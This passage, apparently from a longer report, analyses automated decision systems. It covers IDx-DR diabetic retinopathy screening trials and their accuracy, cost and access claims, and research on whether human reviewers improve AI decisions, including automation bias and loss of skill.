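There are two main ways to train such a system, both described in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025). The single-stage method trains the model and its referral rule together, which lets the model specialize in the cases it will decide itself. The two-stage method leaves a finished model unchanged and trains only the rule, so it is more practical for a bank that bought its model. Both methods need examples of expert decisions, which are expensive to collect, and the paper proposes a way to consult the experts less often during training.

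Training is also mathematically difficult because the true loss, the measure of error to be minimised, jumps when a case moves from "decide" to "refer", while standard training methods need one that changes smoothly. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) is part of a line of theoretical work on when the rule that minimises the surrogate loss also minimises the true loss, including when the system must choose among several experts.

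Other recent methods handle conditions common in real offices. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work on missing expert decisions, limits on each expert's workload, experts who were absent during training, and data that change over time. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) concerns systems that keep learning as cases arrive and can correct an expert's answer. If the system can overrule the expert, a referral no longer guarantees that a person decides the case.

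### The pivotal trial of IDx-DR

The trial that led to IDx-DR's authorisation took place at 10 US primary care sites between January and July 2017. Abràmoff and his co-authors enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

Each patient also had a more thorough examination for comparison. Certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a cross-sectional scan of the retina, and three expert readers graded the pictures without knowing IDx-DR's results. The maker paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and denied the company access to it until the trial ended.

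The researchers could fully analyse 819 patients. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, including a correction for recruiting extra high-risk patients midway through, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could have been slightly below target. For comparison, Abràmoff and his co-authors cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%.

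The system did best on the most serious cases. It caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and 47 of 51 when the researchers also counted swelling that appeared only on the scan.

### Its status and accuracy since then

Digital Diagnostics still sells the product, and its *LumineticsCore®* page markets it to clinics, insurers and patients. The company reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026). FDA's *TPLC* database lists competing products from AEYE Health and Eyenuk in the same category, and Fierce Biotech's *IHealthScreen nabs FDA nod for AI-backed dx to spot mild diabetic retinopathy* reports the clearance of another.

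The maker tested the 2022 update on photographs from the 2017 trial and measured a sensitivity of 87.69% and a specificity of 90.07%. These results show that the new version performs like the old one, but they don't measure how either performs in clinics today.

Results from elsewhere vary widely, often because the studies measured different things. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another.

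Hunfeld and colleagues tested the European version of IDx-DR, which sorts patients into four grades of severity, on 875 patients admitted to the hospital in 2020 and 2021. Only 63.4% got a result, because staff could not photograph 10.5% and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%. Among patients with a result whom an ophthalmologist also examined, the software matched the ophthalmologist's grade in 54.2% of cases, overestimated severity in 41.0% and underestimated it in 4.8%.

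The German researchers ruled out eye drops and second attempts to imitate a busy practice, whereas nearly a quarter of patients in the American trial had needed the drops. Many of the mismatches also involved neighbouring grades, on which specialists often disagree. The German results therefore do not mean that the software had become much worse since 2017. But they show how much the reported accuracy depends on the image check that comes before the score. Patients who got a result had a mean age of 46, compared with 61 for those whose images the software rejected, because older people tend to have smaller pupils and cloudier lenses.

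Better cameras may solve part of this problem. AEYE Health's press release *New Real-World Data Shows AEYE-DS Autonomous AI Achieving a 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that a competing system produced results for 245 of 256 patients without eye drops, after its operator had trained for one hour. The UK's National Health Service took part in a much larger test of eight algorithms on more than 200,000 screening visits. The New Indian Express' *Bengaluru med-tech firm’s AI system demonstrates high accuracy* reports that one of them, made by Remidio, had a sensitivity of 87% for disease that needs a specialist's attention and about 97% for the most advanced stage.

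### What those figures mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes have usable photographs and 10% of them have more than mild retinopathy. The pivotal trial's sensitivity and specificity would give the following results.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a specialist | 87 | 84 |
| Told to return in 12 months | 13 | 816 |

Only 87 of the 171 people sent to a specialist, or 51%, have the disease. In the trial, the figure was 73%, because about 24% of the patients had the disease. The system is just as accurate here as in the trial, but a larger share of the people tested are healthy, so more of the referrals are false alarms.

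Each of the 84 false alarms causes a patient some worry and an unnecessary appointment. The 13 missed patients receive the same message as the 816 healthy ones, so the clinic cannot identify them from the output.

### Information the system never receives

IDx-DR decides from the photographs alone. If a patient mentions new floaters or blurred vision, the software cannot take this into account, and the trial excluded people with such symptoms. Staff therefore have to recognise these patients and send them to a specialist whatever the software's result.

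Some disease is also in parts of the retina that the photographs don't show. When IDx-DR underestimated severity in the German study, an ophthalmologist looking at the same photographs usually did too, probably for this reason.

The system also looks for only one disease. In the trial it gave a "not detected" result to 6 of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and to 13 of the 26 with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. The FDA requires a warning that the product does not screen for glaucoma, but a patient told that the eye test was fine may reasonably assume it does.

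### Drift

Drift is a change in inputs or circumstances after release that makes earlier test results a poor guide to current performance, such as when a clinic buys a different camera. Hanhart and colleagues warn that accuracy may suffer on cameras other than those used for validation, and the FDA authorised IDx-DR for use with only one camera model.

Successful screening can itself cause drift. When a clinic starts screening, many of its patients may be years overdue, and 24% might have the disease. Once the clinic has found and treated them, the share among new patients might fall to 10%. The odds of disease before the test are then about a third of what they were. If the disease still looks the same in photographs, the software would keep producing the same scores, but a score that used to mean a probability of 0.10 would now mean just under 0.04. With the costs in the fraud example,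 that drop would be enough to turn a referral into an automatic "no".

Fraud filters face a harder version of the problem because criminals change their methods on purpose. Removing the human can also remove a source of warnings. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* that autonomous eye-screening systems lose the continual feedback that clinicians' corrections would provide.

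### The same error in every similar case

Clinics that use the same software to read retinal photographs share its weaknesses, whereas doctors have different ones, so one doctor may catch a case that another misses. In the trial, IDx-DR produced more false alarms among patients under 65. Abràmoff and his co-authors think the likely cause is a highly reflective membrane in younger eyes, which the software can mistake for fatty deposits. If they are right, younger patients with this feature could get the same false alarm at every clinic that uses the system.

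Repeating the test does little to prevent missed cases. In a separate study for the FDA, operators took 24 patients through the whole procedure 10 times each, with two cameras. For 23 of the patients, every usable set of photographs led to the same result. If errors were independent, a second test would reduce the share of missed cases from 13% to less than 2%, but with agreement this close, the share would stay near 13%.

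The FDA counted repeat screening as a safeguard because retinopathy progresses slowly and the next test is another chance to find it. This is reasonable when the damage may be easier to see a year later, but it doesn't help a patient whose disease is outside the area photographed, because next year's photographs will cover the same part of the retina.

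## What is gained in speed, cost and access

Organisations accept errors like these because they expect a benefit, which they often call speed. They use the word for three separate claims. The first, and the only one that rules out human decisions altogether, is that a decision has to come faster than any person can act. The second is that a person could make each decision in time, but there are too many for the available staff. The third is that people wait so long for a human decision that many give up.

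Automatic emergency braking is the clearest example of the benefit of speed. It takes half a second, so nobody could approve it in time, however many staff were available. Card payments are a weaker example because an analyst could check one in perhaps 30 seconds, though few customers would accept that wait each time they bought a coffee. A faulty system that makes decisions quickly can also do a lot of damage before anyone stops it.

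England's national eye screening programme for people with diabetes produces around 18 million images a year, and up to three people analyse each one, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare*. In the NHS test of eight AI systems, the software took between 240 milliseconds and 45 seconds to analyse all of a patient's images, while a trained person takes up to 20 minutes. Nobody needs the result within 45 seconds, and the programme already manages to grade its images by hand, but the volume of work takes up money and trained staff that the health service would like to use elsewhere.

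The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* describes patients in northern Tanzania who may wait days or weeks for a doctor at a distant hospital to look at their retinal photographs. Some never come back for treatment. AI could help them by giving faster results, but so could a quicker human service, so the case for AI depends on whether such a service is realistic.

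### A million payments a day

Suppose a payment company handles a million payments a day and an analyst needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take about 8,300 staff hours a day, or more than 1,000 analysts working eight hours each without a break. If a filter scores the payments and analysts check only the most suspicious 0.5%, the work takes about 42 hours, which six people can cover.

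| Payments that analysts check | Time for each | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 30 seconds | 8,333 |
| The most suspicious 5,000 | 30 seconds | 42 |
| The most suspicious 5,000 | 5 minutes | 417 |

The last row is probably more realistic than the second, because suspicious payments are harder to judge than ordinary ones and the analyst may have to phone the cardholder. With those figures, the filter cuts the work by a factor of 20 instead of 200.

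A filter that ranks payments badly saves as many staff hours as one that ranks them well, so the hours saved don't measure how much fraud the analysts will find. If 1,000 of the day's payments are fraudulent and 600 of those are among the 5,000 ranked highest, the analysts never see the other 400.

The smaller workload does not remove the delay. If the 5,000 payments were spread evenly over the day, one would arrive about every 17 seconds, and at 30 seconds each they would keep fewer than two analysts busy at a time. But each customer would still wait at least 30 seconds, and longer at busy times. The company can accept this delay, or it can let the payments through and check them afterwards, in which case all one million decisions are unattended.

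### Eye examinations at the diabetes clinic

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested whether IDx-DR could get more young people with diabetes examined. Only 35% to 72% of them in the United States have the recommended eye checks, and the extra appointment and the journey are common obstacles. The trial, ACCESS, enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at two clinics in Baltimore in 2021 and 2022.

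The researchers randomly assigned 81 of them to a 5–10 minute examination with IDx-DR during their diabetes visit. They referred the other 83 to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, with a scripted explanation of why the check mattered and a handout on how to arrange it. All 81 people in the AI group completed the examination. In the referral group, 18 of 82 did so within six months, or 22%. (The researchers left out one person who had joined another eye study by mistake.)

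The gap is too large to be chance, but it mainly shows the effect of removing the second appointment. Patients in the AI group had the examination at the visit where they enrolled, so they had little opportunity to miss it. A nurse who photographed the same 81 people and sent the pictures to a human grader might have done just as well. Wolf and colleagues considered using remote grading as the comparison, but chose referral because it is the standard of care and because nobody had validated the remote services against patients' later outcomes. They recommend that future studies compare AI with remote grading.

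IDx-DR reported disease in 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. The researchers compare this with the 22% in the referral group, but the 25 had just learned that they might have an eye disease, while people in the referral group had learned only that they were due for a check.

Many of the 25 were also false alarms. The FDA has not authorised IDx-DR for people under 22, so a retina specialist checked every image. Judged against the specialist's readings, the system had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%. Those figures imply that about 10 of the 81 had the disease and about 15 received a false alarm. At least six of the 16 follow-up visits were therefore made by people whom the specialist would have cleared. In the referral group, however, none of the 18 people who were examined had the disease. If the two groups were alike, referral missed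 about ten cases because those patients never went for an examination.

### Clinic days in Bangladesh

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested the claim about volume at an eye hospital in Rangpur. The trial randomised clinic days instead of patients. IDx-DR's result decided what happened next on 51 days and did not on the other 54. Patients there come without appointments, and far more come than the clinic can see, so another patient could immediately use any time the software freed. In a clinic with appointments, the result would have depended on how many extra slots the schedulers added.

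Staff photographed the eligible diabetes patients on both AI days and ordinary days. On AI days, patients whom the software cleared went home without seeing one of the three retina specialists, while on ordinary days everyone saw a specialist. Completed visits per specialist hour for patients with diabetes were about 40% higher on AI days than on ordinary days (1.59 compared with 1.14). For all the clinic's patients, they were about 21% higher (4.05 compared with 3.36). The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, used the larger figure in the title of its press release, *Study Finds Autonomous AI Boosts Medical Caregivers' Productivity by 40% in Bangladesh* (2023).

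Specialists saw about 1.12 diabetes patients an hour on both ordinary days (920 in 819 hours) and AI days (858 in 763 hours). The increase on AI days came from another 331 patients whom the software cleared without a specialist. This is still a gain in capacity, because other patients could take those 331 places.

The benefit of the extra capacity is less clear. The specialists scheduled an average of 0.70 treatments for diabetic eye disease per ordinary day and 0.61 per AI day, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial showed no sign of an increase, but with so few treatments it could have missed a modest one. Abramoff and colleagues also calculate that productivity rose by a factor of 2.65 after adjustment for how sick the patients were. Nearly all of that increase comes from the specialists seeing a sicker mix of patients, since the software had sent the healthy ones home.

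The trial counted only the specialists' hours. Photographing each patient took about ten minutes, so the 494 patients who took part on AI days needed about 82 hours of the camera operators' time. At their usual pace of about 3.3 patients an hour, the specialists would have needed about 100 hours for the 331 visits they avoided, and probably less, because healthy patients tend to take less time. Replacing 100 specialist hours with 82 operator hours is worthwhile where retina specialists are scarce, but it saves little staff time overall. Some of the work may also have moved elsewhere, because the researchers advised the cleared patients, as a precaution, to have a general eye examination within three months instead of the usual 12.

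### The value of an immediate answer

A trial in Rwanda comes closer than ACCESS to isolating the effect of waiting. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, researchers used AI to screen 827 people with diabetes and randomised the 275 it flagged to hear the result either immediately or after a person had graded the images. In the immediate group, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% in the delayed group. Wolf and colleagues note that the delay was only three to five days. The statistical evidence is borderline, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly 5% of the time.

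A larger trial in Tanzania, with 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, had similar results. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced them in October 2026 in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*. Among those whose disease needed a specialist, 35.9% of the AI group attended within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard screening group. Those who attended did so after an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard screening group.

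Most of the 26-day difference was presumably time that photographs spent waiting to be read and patients spent waiting for a phone call, since software may read a patient's images only 20 minutes faster than a person. The AI group also received face-to-face counselling, which the International Centre for Eye Health accepts may explain part of the result. A hospital that hired another grader and gave patients their results the same day might achieve some of the same improvement without AI, although hiring is hard where trained staff are scarce. Even with AI, nearly two-thirds of the patients who needed a specialist had not seen one after eight weeks.

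The distinction between working time and waiting time also matters for the very large savings that other medical studies report. *Reducing the workload of medical diagnosis through artificial intelligence* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 51 studies, and 44 found that AI reduced diagnostic time, often by more than 90%. One, on prostate scans, found an increase of about 10%. The AI made the diagnosis alone in only about a quarter of the studies. The percentages also cover only the diagnostic step, not the patient's whole wait. Cutting a ten-minute reading to six seconds is a 99% reduction, but it makes little difference to a patient who then waits three weeks for an appointment. The reviewers searched for papers that mentioned "efficiency" or "workload", which probably favoured studies that found savings.

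### What a saving has to include

Reducing the cost of each decision does not always reduce the cost of the whole service. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, IDx-DR would give 84 false alarms and 829 all-clears. Suppose human grading costs 10 euros a patient, the software costs 3 euros a patient, and an unnecessary specialist appointment costs 60 euros. Suppose also that human graders would have given 40 false alarms, and that the clinic pays them to re-read a tenth of the software's all-clears.

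| Item | Effect on the budget for 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Human grading avoided | +€10,000 |
| Software fees | −€3,000 |
| 44 additional false alarms | −€2,640 |
| Re-reading 83 all-clears | −€830 |
| Net saving | €3,530 |

The two prices suggest a saving of 7,000 euros, but the clinic saves about half of that and still has to pay for handling complaints and appeals. If the software caused about 100 more false alarms than the graders, the saving would disappear. The table also leaves out missed disease. This could outweigh everything in the table if the software missed more cases than the graders, or add to the saving if it missed fewer.

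Real products differ by much more than 100 false alarms per 1,000 patients. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, reports that the systems in the NHS test wrongly flagged between 43 and 614 of every 1,000 visits with no visible retinopathy.

The consequences of a false alarm depend on where the patient goes next. Rudnicka and colleagues propose that the software clear low-risk patients and send all the others to human graders. A false alarm would then lead to one or more extra readings instead of a hospital appointment, and the software would decide alone only when it cleared a patient. Tufail, Kapetanakis and colleagues had earlier studied the cost-effectiveness of older software in the English programme, either replacing the first human grader or sorting the images before that grader sees them.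 In the second role, a false alarm still uses the first grader's time, so a system that flags 61.4% of healthy patients would leave that grader with most of the work.

A second automatic check can also reduce the cost of false alarms. HealthDay's *AI-OCT-Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 276 patients whose eye photographs suggested swelling at the centre of the retina. Normally all such patients go to a specialist, and 69.1% of referrals in the standard group were false alarms. In the other group, AI also analysed a cross-sectional scan of the retina, and 24.1% of referrals were false alarms, with no missed cases. A full account of the savings would include the cost of the scanner and its operator.

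There is little direct evidence on total cost. Wolf and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which autonomous screening saved patients and caregivers money, but neither ACCESS nor the Bangladesh trial measured the cost of the whole service. Rudnicka and colleagues write that the software "could provide a cost-effective solution", but they assessed its accuracy, not its cost.

Low prices also depend on wide use, because companies have to recover their fixed costs. Hunt and colleagues estimate that properly validating a diagnostic system often costs tens of millions of dollars. A company that spends 20 million dollars has to recover 200 dollars per examination if it sells 100,000 examinations, but only 2 dollars if it sells ten million. Most products have not achieved wide use. According to Hunt and colleagues, even the most widely used medical AI devices reach fewer than 1% of the patients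 who could benefit.

### Who paid for the evidence

The US National Eye Institute and a charity, the Diabetes Research Connection, funded ACCESS, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Finds AI–Driven Eye Exams Increase Screening Rates for Youth with Diabetes* (2024). However, Michael Abràmoff, who co-authored the study, declared that he had been an investor, director and consultant at Digital Diagnostics, The Hospitalist reports. He was also the first author of the Bangladesh study. That trial's protocol, Orbis' *Bangladesh PRODUCTIVity in Eyecare (B-PRODUCTIVE) Trial* (2022), lists the eye-care charity Orbis as sponsor and Digital Diagnostics as a collaborator.

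These ties don't make the results wrong. The researchers registered both trials in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering outcome afterwards, and they published the figures that show the limits of their headline numbers. The ties may have more influence on what researchers choose to compare the system with. A manufacturer has more to gain from a trial that compares its system with missed appointments than from one that compares it with a fast human grading service.

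The Tanzanian trial had charitable funding, and its results agree with the claim that immediate answers bring more patients to a specialist. The NHS test was also independent of the manufacturers. A public body and two charities paid for it, and the researchers gave the companies no access to the images or the human grades. But only eight of the 25 invited companies took part, and Digital Diagnostics was not among them. Companies that doubted their own products had good reason to decline, so the eight may have better products than the market as a whole.

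All of the randomised trials described here concern diabetic eye disease, which progresses slowly and which staff can photograph in minutes. They are weak evidence about lending, hiring or benefits, where a wrongful refusal can leave someone without a home or an income and the person may not be routinely reassessed a year later. Evidence is also missing elsewhere in medicine, and a Utah pilot of AI prescribing has yet to produce firm data on its benefits. Even for eye screening, researchers are still testing whether AI improves access in ordinary American clinics. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* is the protocol for a trial in community health centres, which serve many uninsured patients. Fewer than a third of these centres offer eye care on site, so an examination during an ordinary visit could make a large difference.

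## Whether a human reviewer improves the decisions

An organisation that runs an unattended system can pay a person to check each decision before it takes effect. The check improves the decisions only if the reviewer fixes more mistakes than they introduce. The new mistakes are easy to overlook, because someone who overrules a correct decision usually believes they have caught an error.

### When review raises accuracy

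Suppose a system is right with probability *a*. When it is wrong, the reviewer corrects it with probability *h*. When it is right, the reviewer spoils the decision with probability *f*. The final decision is right if the system was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the system was wrong and the reviewer corrected it. The joint accuracy is therefore:

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

Review helps only when this is greater than *a*, which rearranges to:

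*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct decisions the system makes for each wrong one, which is 19 at 95% accuracy and 49 at 98%. A reviewer who corrects half of the wrong decisions and spoils 2% of the right ones has an *h*/*f* of 25, and so improves the decisions at 95% accuracy but not at 98%.

| System's accuracy | Wrong decisions corrected, per 1,000 | Right decisions spoiled, per 1,000 | Accuracy after review |
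|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 16 | 88.4% |
| 95% | 25 | 19 | 95.6% |
| 98% | 10 | about 20 | 97.0% |
| 99.5% | 2 or 3 | about 20 | 97.8% |

The reviewer is equally careful in every row, but a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. When the system's accuracy is above about 96.2%, this reviewer introduces more errors than they fix. At 98%, a reviewer who catches half of the errors would improve the results only if they overturned less than about 1% of the correct decisions.

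The lower rows probably overstate how much the reviewer helps. They keep *h* at 0.5, but a better system has probably stopped making the obvious mistakes, leaving the ones that are hard to spot.

Accuracy also treats all errors as equally bad. In the card-fraud example, a missed fraud costs 100 euros and a wrongly blocked payment costs 10. Suppose the filter is 98% accurate and all 20 of its errors in 1,000 payments are missed frauds. The reviewer catches 10 of them, which saves 1,000 euros, and wrongly blocks about 20 genuine payments, which costs 200. Accuracy falls to 97%, but the bank gains 800 euros before paying the reviewer. At 4 euros a check, reviewing all 1,000 payments costs 4,000 euros, so the bank should still send only the doubtful ones to a person.

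The formula works only when there is a right answer to compare decisions with. A retina either has the disease or doesn't, but two competent recruiters can disagree about which applicant is better, and then it is unclear what *h* and *f* would measure.

### Doctors with AI, and AI alone

Most medical studies compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't. That comparison can justify buying the software, but researchers also have to test the AI alone to find out whether the doctor improves on its answers.

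*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested 61 readers from 17 countries on scans of 360 men, 122 of whom had clinically significant cancer. Each reader assessed a share of the scans twice, once with the AI's output and once without, at least four weeks apart. The main measure was the probability that a patient with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a patient without it. This was 0.882 for readers on their own, 0.916 for readers with AI and 0.947 for the AI alone, so the AI's output closed only about half of the gap between the readers and the AI.

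Less experienced readers gained about three times as much from the AI as experts did. The study used old scans from the project that developed the system, which may have favoured the AI. It measured only how well readers ranked patients, not how many errors they would make at a given threshold.

A randomised trial by Djinbachian and colleagues, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence vs Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (2024), compared AI alone with doctors assisted by AI in classifying very small polyps found during colonoscopies. The trial randomly assigned 467 patients at one institution to have their polyps classified by the AI alone or by a doctor who had seen the AI's answer. Judged against laboratory tests of whether each polyp was precancerous, the AI alone was right for 77.2% of polyps and the doctors with AI for 72.1%. Chance could explain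 that difference, but the trial was designed to test whether the AI alone was acceptably close to the doctors with AI, and it was.

The AI alone did clearly better when the diagnoses were used to set the date of the patient's next colonoscopy. Its classifications led to the same interval as the laboratory's in 91.5% of cases, compared with 82.1% for the doctors. The endoscopist Douglas Rex, in *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, thinks this result is an artefact, because the researchers let the doctors diagnose a type of polyp that neither people nor current software can reliably recognise at that size. If he is right, the doctors did worse because they used an option they should not have been given, although reviewers also make decisions worse this way in practice.

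The two arrangements may also make different kinds of error. *Comparing Endoscopist Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps Assisted by Artificial Intelligence* (Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues, 2024), an early report of the trial, found that the AI alone recognised 89.7% of precancerous polyps and the assisted doctors 85.3%. The doctors recognised 69.6% of harmless polyps, compared with 58.4% for the AI. Neither difference was statistically significant. If they were real, the better arrangement would depend on which error does more harm.

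An AI system that performs as well as doctors may still not be good enough to replace a laboratory test. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* (Zivic, Jakovljevic and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the evidence does not yet support discarding small polyps without a laboratory test based on an AI classification.

### What hundreds of experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of earlier research, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that it could combine studies with different scoring systems. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

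The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. If the AI was better, the combination trailed it by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments show how this happens:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

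The AI was equally accurate on birds and hotel reviews, so people had to reach the same *h*/*f*, about 2.7, to improve on it. They did so with birds but not with hotel reviews, where they were barely better than chance on their own and so had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems with 1,955 results from 420 papers. They found the same pattern, with people using AI beating people alone by 0.53 but trailing the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included the AI's performance alone, and the experiments differed so much that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, with small checks by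 the researchers. Still, the new analysis shares almost no studies with the old one, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a worker who receives AI advice to derive two thresholds, one at which the advice improves the worker's performance and another at which the AI would perform better without the worker. A system that has passed both thresholds still helps every worker who uses it, even though it would perform better alone.

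In some studies, people advised by AI did much worse than the AI alone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people trying to detect lies got 76% right with advice from a model that was right 90% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

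### Where people add value

A human reviewer helps more when the system sends them the cases where it is least confident. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at Google DeepMind in which people and an AI judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority's verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

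The system makes about 7 right decisions for each wrong one at 87.7% accuracy, but only about 1.5 at 60.5%. Even a mediocre reviewer can therefore help at the lower accuracy.

Jain and colleagues then showed the raters web evidence that the AI had found for the difficult sentences, without its reasoning or verdict. This raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Adding the AI's verdict and confidence made the raters rely too much on the AI. Once raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their judgements. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off using results from the same sentences, which may make the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new ones.

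Another approach is to hide the AI's answer from the reviewer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared two procedures using more than 41,000 human judgements from 10 datasets on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. In the usual procedure, a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge the case separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides if they disagree. The alternative was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

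Their figures also allow an estimate of what the people in the usual procedure contributed. In 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person initially disagreed. The person adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of these cases, and so kept a wrong answer in about 14. In another 13 cases, the AI was wrong and the person disagreed, and the person kept the right answer in about 10. As reviewers of the AI, they therefore replaced about 14 right answers with wrong ones and corrected about 10 wrong ones. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, *h* is about 0.45 and *f* about 0.18. The ratio is 2.5, below the 3.3 they needed to improve on the AI's accuracy.

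By the same calculation, the tiebreaker spoils about six right answers and corrects about six wrong ones. On these rounded averages, the AI with two people working independently of it was therefore about as accurate as the AI alone. Results were better on some datasets, especially where the people were good at the task. The procedure also takes a lot of human work, because one person has to judge every case and a second has to judge between 22% and 49%.

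The largest success for people working with AI is in breast screening. Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan, the standard practice. Using AI also reduced the reading work by 44%. The trial is strong evidence for giving radiologists AI, but it doesn't show how much the radiologists added to the AI's performance because it had no group in which the AI decided alone.

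Experiments that show the person and the AI the same photograph also do not measure what people can add from information the AI never receives, such as an eye patient's symptoms.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. It lowers *h* because the reviewer stops looking for errors or dismisses the evidence they see.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A hospital that estimated *h* from its radiologists' unaided accuracy would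 have put it at about 0.8, but the true figure for reviewing these suggestions was between 0.2 and 0.5.

The experiment included far more wrong suggestions than a real product would give, and no patient's health depended on the answers, so the drop in a real clinic could be smaller. A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, median sensitivity for the cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

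Warning people about the problem may not solve it. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, and those who received faulty suggestions still reasoned worse than those who received sound ones. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat.

These radiologists followed wrong advice, whereas the people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues used mostly ignored advice, right or wrong. Much of the difference may come from when they saw the advice. People who see the AI's suggestion first tend to start from it, while those who have already committed to an answer are reluctant to drop it. Trust also matters, and the radiologists had just seen the supposed AI get ten cases in a row right. A deployer can therefore change *h* and *f* considerably by deciding when reviewers see the output, although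 reducing one kind of error may increase the other.

### Loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Operators get less practice as a machine takes over more of their work, but they still have to step in when something unusual happens, which is when the job demands the most skill.

The clearest medical evidence comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding polyps. The researchers looked only at procedures the doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one precancerous polyp in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

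Nobody randomised these patients, and a change in who came for a colonoscopy could explain part of the drop. The study is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. If the effect is real, it undermines the common plan of having staff take over when a system fails. It would also mean that a reviewer who passed a test before the system was introduced might fail the same test a year later.

### Approval fatigue

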